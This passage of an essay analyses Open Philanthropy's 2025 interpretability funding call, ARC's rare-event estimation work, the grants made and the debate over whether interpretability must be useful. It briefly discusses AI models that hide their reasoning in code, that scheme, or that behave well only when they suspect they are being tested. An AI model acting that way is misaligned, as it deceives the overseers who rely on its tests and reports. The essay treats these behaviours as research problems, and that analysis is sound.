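ARC expects these explanations to be about as large and incomprehensible as the network, and wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use them. Nearly all other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that a person can follow. An explanation of ARC's kind could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

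The principle is easiest to test on networks with random weights, where there is little to explain. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks made only of MLP layers, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of activations, without running the network on any input. For instance, if a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after ReLU is

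$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399.$$

Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For later layers, the method also tracks variances, correlations and *cumulants*, numbers that describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

For a network of fixed depth and large enough width $n$, the researchers proved that their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of about $n$ at the same accuracy, if the required accuracy is fairly high. In experiments with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, it was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling.

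The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. With about as much compute as 5,695 random samples require, it could estimate probabilities near two in a million with an error under 30%. Random sampling with the same amount of compute is worse than always guessing zero once the probability drops below about one in 5,700. The method beat every alternative until the probabilities fell to around two in 100 million.

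This is the best evidence for Open Philanthropy's preference, because a method related to activation extrapolation clearly beats random sampling on the task tested. The method also gets its information from the weights, as a search for hidden passwords would require. But the networks tested were random, so they had no hidden passwords. A random network's activations stay close to a bell curve because each neuron adds up many unrelated terms, and training creates relationships that break this pattern. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update an explanation every time training changes the weights, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

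The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth even in untrained networks. It was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four, and with eight layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models, including the trained network with 432 parameters. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd started a contest for better estimates on random networks, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's contest page describes white-box methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, has returned as executive director to work on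 this agenda, as *Returning to ARC* explains.

If the methods ever work on trained models, ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. But this training could lower the estimate by making it wrong instead of making the model safer. The estimator therefore has to stay accurate even on a network that training has, in effect, optimized against it, which is a much stricter requirement than accuracy on random weights.

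### What a formal input distribution leaves out

Activation extrapolation on language models has so far used random strings of independent tokens, which rarely resemble real requests. If each token in a 30-token request has a probability of one in 1,000, that exact request has a probability of $10^{-90}$. Even all sensible requests together make up a tiny part of such a distribution, so the estimate mostly describes how the model responds to gibberish.

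Wu and Hilton suggested generating the inputs with another language model, which would make them realistic while still giving every text an exact probability. But the estimate would still be relative to that generator. People may later give the tested model new tools, ask it about events that haven't happened yet or invent new attacks, and no formula written before release can determine how often they will.

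One way around this is to choose a very broad distribution that gives some probability to anything the model might meet. If no input is more than $k$ times as likely in real use as under $D$, then

$$p_{\text{use}}\le k\,p.$$

In the example with three features, the customer whose requests always have two of them corresponds to $k=10{,}000$, so a test rate of one in a million allows a real rate of up to one in 100. $k$ grows as the distribution gets broader. If $k$ is a billion, a developer who wants a real failure rate below one in a million would have to show that $p$ is below $10^{-15}$. Brute-force sampling can't check an estimate that small, and the experiments on language models stop at about $10^{-9}$. Open Philanthropy's preference for known ground truth is sensible for developing methods, but ground truth may not be available for the probabilities that matter most.

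The bad output needs a formal definition too. A single forbidden token is easy to define, but a developer worried about one could filter it out. For anything more complicated, Wu and Hilton propose using another model as a judge, for example to decide whether a piece of code contains bugs. The judge's mistakes then affect the estimate. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and real catastrophes happen once in a billion, even a perfect estimation method will give an estimate of about one in 10,000. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a catastrophe so strictly that a model could never meet the definition by accident. That addresses false alarms, but a model more capable than the judge might still cause a catastrophe that the judge fails to recognize.

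## The requirements compared, and what was funded

Estimating rare misbehavior is one of two areas that had no eligibility criteria. The table shows what Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted from proposals in all eight areas, with the star or dagger from the main page of the call.

| Area | Required | Preferred | What the project would produce | What it would be judged against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
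| Applications of white-box techniques (star) | A comparison of the strongest white-box and black-box methods | A reusable benchmark; an explanation of any failure | A practical use of a model's internals | The best black-box method on the same task |
| Activation monitoring | Strong baselines; monitoring, not steering | Probes that read outputs, detect falsehoods, keep working on new data and can learn off-policy | A probe that flags bad actions | The monitored model finetuned as a classifier or, with few labels, a prompted model |
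| Finding feature representations | A named limitation of sparse dictionary learning | A substantially new method; tests on SAEBench; checks that the probe didn't invent the feature | A way to find features | Existing methods; random labels; a randomized model |
| Toy models | An important unexplained phenomenon, or a network that is both informative and tractable | A connection to language models | A toy model that explains the phenomenon, or a fully explained network | Nothing specified |
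| Externalizing reasoning | A wider gap between performance with and without written reasoning; reasoning in natural language; a compute budget | Nothing listed | A training method | Existing techniques, such as those behind DeepSeek r1 |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Nothing | Realistic networks and algorithms, if the algorithm is known | A set of tasks for interpretability methods | A known algorithm, or a goal the researchers have argued for |
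| More transparent architectures (dagger) | A language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m; evidence that it is easier to interpret; a compute budget | An analysis of the cost of reaching frontier capabilities | A new kind of language model | A conventional language model |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior (star) | Nothing | Cases that brute-force sampling can check; better activation extrapolation | An estimate of a very small probability | The frequency found by brute force |

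Open Philanthropy required applicants to compare their methods with the strongest competing ones only for white-box applications and activation monitoring. Applicants who wanted to find features or build toy models instead needed a good question, such as which weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) they would address or which puzzle in language models they would explain.

Externalized reasoning and new architectures had the longest lists of conditions, probably because training language models is expensive. Open Philanthropy also warned that it might hold large projects in these two areas to the rules for "moonshots", a separate area for entirely new approaches to superintelligence. Moonshot applicants had to explain how their approach would avoid or reduce scheming.

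The two starred areas differed sharply in how much an applicant had to prove, so a star was no guide to the burden of proof. Applications of white-box techniques required a comparison with the strongest black-box method. The guide lists low-probability estimation among these applications, but an applicant could have avoided the comparison by submitting the same project under rare misbehavior. I doubt that the evaluators would have let a weak proposal through on this technicality.

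The lack of conditions for benchmarks is harder to defend. Applicants did not have to show that a good score on their benchmark predicts anything else, and AuditBench later found that tools could do well on simple tests without helping an investigator. Even a mild condition, such as asking applicants to explain what a high score would let someone do, would have addressed this without ruling out theoretical work.

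### What counts as a task

The areas are also hard to compare because the word "task" has several meanings. Under white-box applications it means a practical use, such as making a model forget how to produce a virus. In a benchmark it often means a test with a known answer, and in work on toy models it means a research question.

Refusals, for example, could be studied in several ways. A researcher with a practical aim would try to reduce wrong refusals by more than a good prompt does, without increasing harmful answers. A benchmark builder might train a network to refuse according to a written rule, then score other people's methods by whether they recover the rule. A researcher using a toy model could ask why a network would represent harm separately from its decision to refuse, then check the answer in a real language model.

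These projects can succeed or fail independently. A method that recovers the rule perfectly may still reduce wrong refusals less than adding one line of English to the prompt would, and a correct answer to the research question may not yield a method.

Activation monitoring mixes two of these meanings. Its purpose is practical, but researchers measure success on examples they have labeled as honest or dishonest, so the score is useful only to the extent that those examples resemble real lies. The probes that had partly learned to detect disobedience scored well until von Klinski and colleagues changed the examples.

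Open Philanthropy's requirements for interpretability research were more uniform in an earlier call for proposals, in 2021. Chris Olah, a pioneer of reverse engineering neural networks, wrote the interpretability part of that call. He wanted progress toward turning trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. The 2025 areas on features and toy models kept this aim, but Open Philanthropy also added a starred area in which methods based on understanding a model had to compete with prompting and finetuning.

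### How much the funder spent

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's annual giving for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, partly credits the request for proposals. According to Berger, better models had made AI safety experiments easier, and by early 2025 the field lacked money and people more than promising approaches. The funder also changed its approval process so that the team could decide on applications faster, and other teams were considering a similar change.

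It is hard to say how much of the $111 million increase came from the call. Open Philanthropy had expected to spend about $40 million on it, which would be 36% of the increase. The real amount could be much higher, but the technical safety team also funds work in other ways. In a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving mentions general support for organizations such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research, as well as new initiatives that the team helps to start. The team had only three grantmakers at the time.

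The average grant in 2025 was below $785,000, toward the lower end of the announced range of $50,000 to $5 million. This average could reflect a few very large grants and many small ones.

Berger doesn't divide the total by research area. Open Philanthropy's list of grants gives each grant's title, organization, focus area, amount and date, but not the call it came from or which of the 21 research areas it belongs to. The focus area is usually "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which also covers policy institutes and training courses. There is therefore no public breakdown of what the eight areas received.

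### Which grants came from the call

Individual grant descriptions are sometimes more informative. The table shows four grants for interpretability or for closely related work on written reasoning.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject | Link to the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | $218,000 | Encoded reasoning | Confirmed |
| Meridian | $244,614 | Avoiding encoded reasoning | Not stated |
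| Stanford University | $743,500 | Interpretability | Not stated |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | Interpretability research and teaching | Not stated |

The only confirmed grant is outside the eight areas. Good Ventures attributes it to a request for proposals on technical AI safety (*University of Maryland — Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs*). The grant paid for a year of work by Ashwinee Panda and Tom Goldstein on whether models hide intermediate steps when they write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. Encoded reasoning had its own starred area in the cluster on sophisticated misbehavior. It also matters for externalized reasoning, because writing out more reasoning doesn't make a model more transparent if it writes in a private code.

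Meridian's grant has a similar subject and the same date, June 2025, but no stated connection to the call. It is one of ten grants from that month in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*. The others range from $12,545 for a workshop to over $8 million for a think tank, and none of the ten has interpretability in its title. These titles are weak evidence about the call as a whole, because the funder made more than 200 technical safety grants that year and a title like "Study on Frontier Model Behavior" could cover almost any method.

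The grant to Stanford is definitely for interpretability. Good Ventures names Christopher Potts as the research leader, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates the award to April 2025. That would have been very early for a grant from the call, because even someone who applied on the first day would have needed a quick process to get a decision by late April. Potts is also a coauthor of AxBench, which Open Philanthropy had helped fund before the call existed. The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy was continuing to support a group it already knew.

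Open Philanthropy describes the last grant as two years of support for work led by Atticus Geiger, including open-source course materials and a mentorship program. The description doesn't include a date or a call for proposals, so even less is certain about this grant.

Coefficient Giving also funded Hollinsworth and colleagues' large study of lie detection, which closely matches the call's goals for probes, but that doesn't show that the money came from the call. Much of the other later work in these areas came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, which didn't need this call to pursue interpretability. Their results show whether the funder chose promising areas, but not whether its grants made a difference.

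### The call that closed in 2026

The funder has since shifted away from open calls. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), an employee who posts as lukeprog wrote that the AI teams now put more effort into identifying missing projects, recruiting a founder for each and helping that person start. This takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications, and according to lukeprog, the funder had to close a request for proposals to make the shift.

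The technical safety call is an unlikely candidate, since its ordinary deadline had passed more than a year earlier. A separate call on AI governance fits much better. Open Philanthropy had hoped to keep that call open indefinitely but closed it on 25 January 2026. The notice on the call's page gives the same reason, that Open Philanthropy had decided to use more staff time to look for important gaps.

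Money was not the constraint, since the post predicts around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, although Berger had cautioned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. One commenter asked why the funder didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, whom lukeprog names as a member of the team, replied that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating them less thoroughly than a year before, but called this a personal impression.

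Less scrutiny would be a particular problem for interpretability. A reviewer can quickly check that an applicant has a baseline, but must know the methods well to judge whether it is the strongest one available. Open Philanthropy had already acknowledged that it might lack the expertise to judge new architectures.

### Whether interpretability has to be useful

The rule about black-box baselines reflects one side of a dispute, which became more open during 2025, over whether interpretability researchers should have to show that their work is useful for something.

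Samuel Marks argued in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* (2025) that interpretability researchers should validate their insights through downstream applications. Researchers who study the inside of a model can easily convince themselves of an explanation that is wrong, or one that is right but unimportant. If an insight lets them solve a problem that nobody can solve without it, that is good evidence that the insight is real and significant. Marks doesn't require the problem to matter in itself. It can be artificial, and researchers may choose one that suits their method.

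SHIFT, a technique that Marks and colleagues developed earlier and that the guide suggests for improving probes, addresses such a problem. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell nurses from professors, but every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man. Nobody can tell from the labels whether the classifier has learned profession or gender, so more training on the same data won't help. With SHIFT, a person looks at the features the classifier uses and removes the ones that concern gender. The example is contrived, since anyone could collect better data, but it shows that understanding a classifier's features can make it possible to correct the classifier without new data.

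Marks's standard is therefore easier to meet than Open Philanthropy's in that Marks would accept an unrealistic task. Open Philanthropy wanted realistic tasks, partly because it cared about solving them. Marks's standard is harder to meet in that Marks wants the method to outperform the baselines, while Open Philanthropy would accept a project that honestly reported doing worse than prompting.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team had largely given up on fully reverse engineering networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, picks a measurable task that stands in for the problem, and tries the simplest method first, often a prompt, a probe or reading the model's chain of thought. It uses more complicated methods only when those fail. The team still does open-ended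 exploration, but for a limited time before checking the results on a concrete task.

Several beliefs support this approach. Very capable AI may arrive before anyone fully understands a network, and progress toward full understanding has been slower than the team once hoped. Current models also behave in ways worth investigating for safety, so researchers no longer have to wait for realistic problems. And without an objective task, researchers may spend years improving something that doesn't matter. The team's disappointing results with SAEs fit this concern.

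Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's sparse transformer work, defended the older goal within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In one argument, Gao compares interpretability to debugging. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program learns a little from each run and can form a misleading picture of what is wrong. A debugger shows the program's state directly and may reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao expects a similar benefit from understanding networks, especially when different explanations predict the same outward behavior, as they would for a scheming model.

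Gao's other main argument is that future models will probably differ a lot from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works. Gao also disputes that the ambitious program has stalled, and points to circuits that have become simpler while remaining faithful to the model.

In a hypothetical case, a steering vector reduces a model's rate of deception in a set of tests from 20% to 2%. The vector might weaken whatever makes the model deceive people, or it might make the model more suspicious that it is being tested, so that it behaves well during the tests. The score would be the same either way, but someone who understood the mechanism could tell which had happened.

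A pragmatist can reply that the tests were badly chosen, and that the researchers should add situations in which the model has no reason to suspect anything. I think this is right, but the researchers would know to add those situations only if they had already considered that the vector might work through suspicion. The hardest problems are the ones nobody has thought of, and Olah's 2021 text was about these.

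Gao's position is weakest on how to recognize understanding. SAE latents can look interpretable even when the network is random, and many different circuits can reproduce the same behavior equally well. Measures such as the size of a circuit at a given accuracy give ambitious researchers a target. Reconstruction error was also a target, but years of reducing it did not make SAEs better than simple baselines. Marks's test has the advantage that an illusory interpretation will usually fail it.

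The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, at least under Marks's version of the test. Gao and colleagues' explanation of their bracket circuit passed a test of this kind by correctly predicting a new failure on long lists. No developer urgently needs to know about this failure, but an artificial problem can test an explanation long before the method is useful in a product.

The disagreement is about how well a method's performance today predicts its later value, and how much time there is. I agree with Gao on the first point for young methods. When Open Philanthropy published its guide, weight decomposition worked only on networks built for testing and could not have outperformed prompting on any task. A rule that every project must outperform black-box methods would have excluded it, so the funder was right to require strong baselines only in areas explicitly about practical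 use.

On the second point, opinion among funders and companies has moved toward the pragmatists. Berger's letter describes growing attention to the possibility that very advanced AI will arrive soon, and Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward work that could help within 18 months. If they are right about the timing, research that needs a decade to produce useful results loses most of its value unless something speeds it up.

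### Schmidt Sciences' call on deception

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, limited its 2026 pilot program to new interpretability methods that detect and reduce deceptive behavior in AI models. Applicants from any country had until 26 May to request between $300,000 and $1 million for one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability* (2026). Staff and outside reviewers were to judge proposals on their fit with the research agenda, rigor, potential impact and feasibility.

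The two funders' interests overlap. The guide had already directed applicants working on rare misbehavior to SAFE-AI, another Schmidt Sciences program. In Open Philanthropy's call, a method for detecting deception would have fit under activation monitoring, and a method for reducing it under white-box applications. Both areas required a strong baseline.

Schmidt Sciences' focus on detecting deception avoids much of the argument over usefulness, because a reliable way to do this would clearly be useful, but it covers a narrower range of research than Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. A researcher who wanted to study how networks compute in superposition, or what a model's basic parts are, would have had to explain to Schmidt Sciences how the question related to deception. Open Philanthropy would have accepted either question if the applicant could explain why the answer was important.
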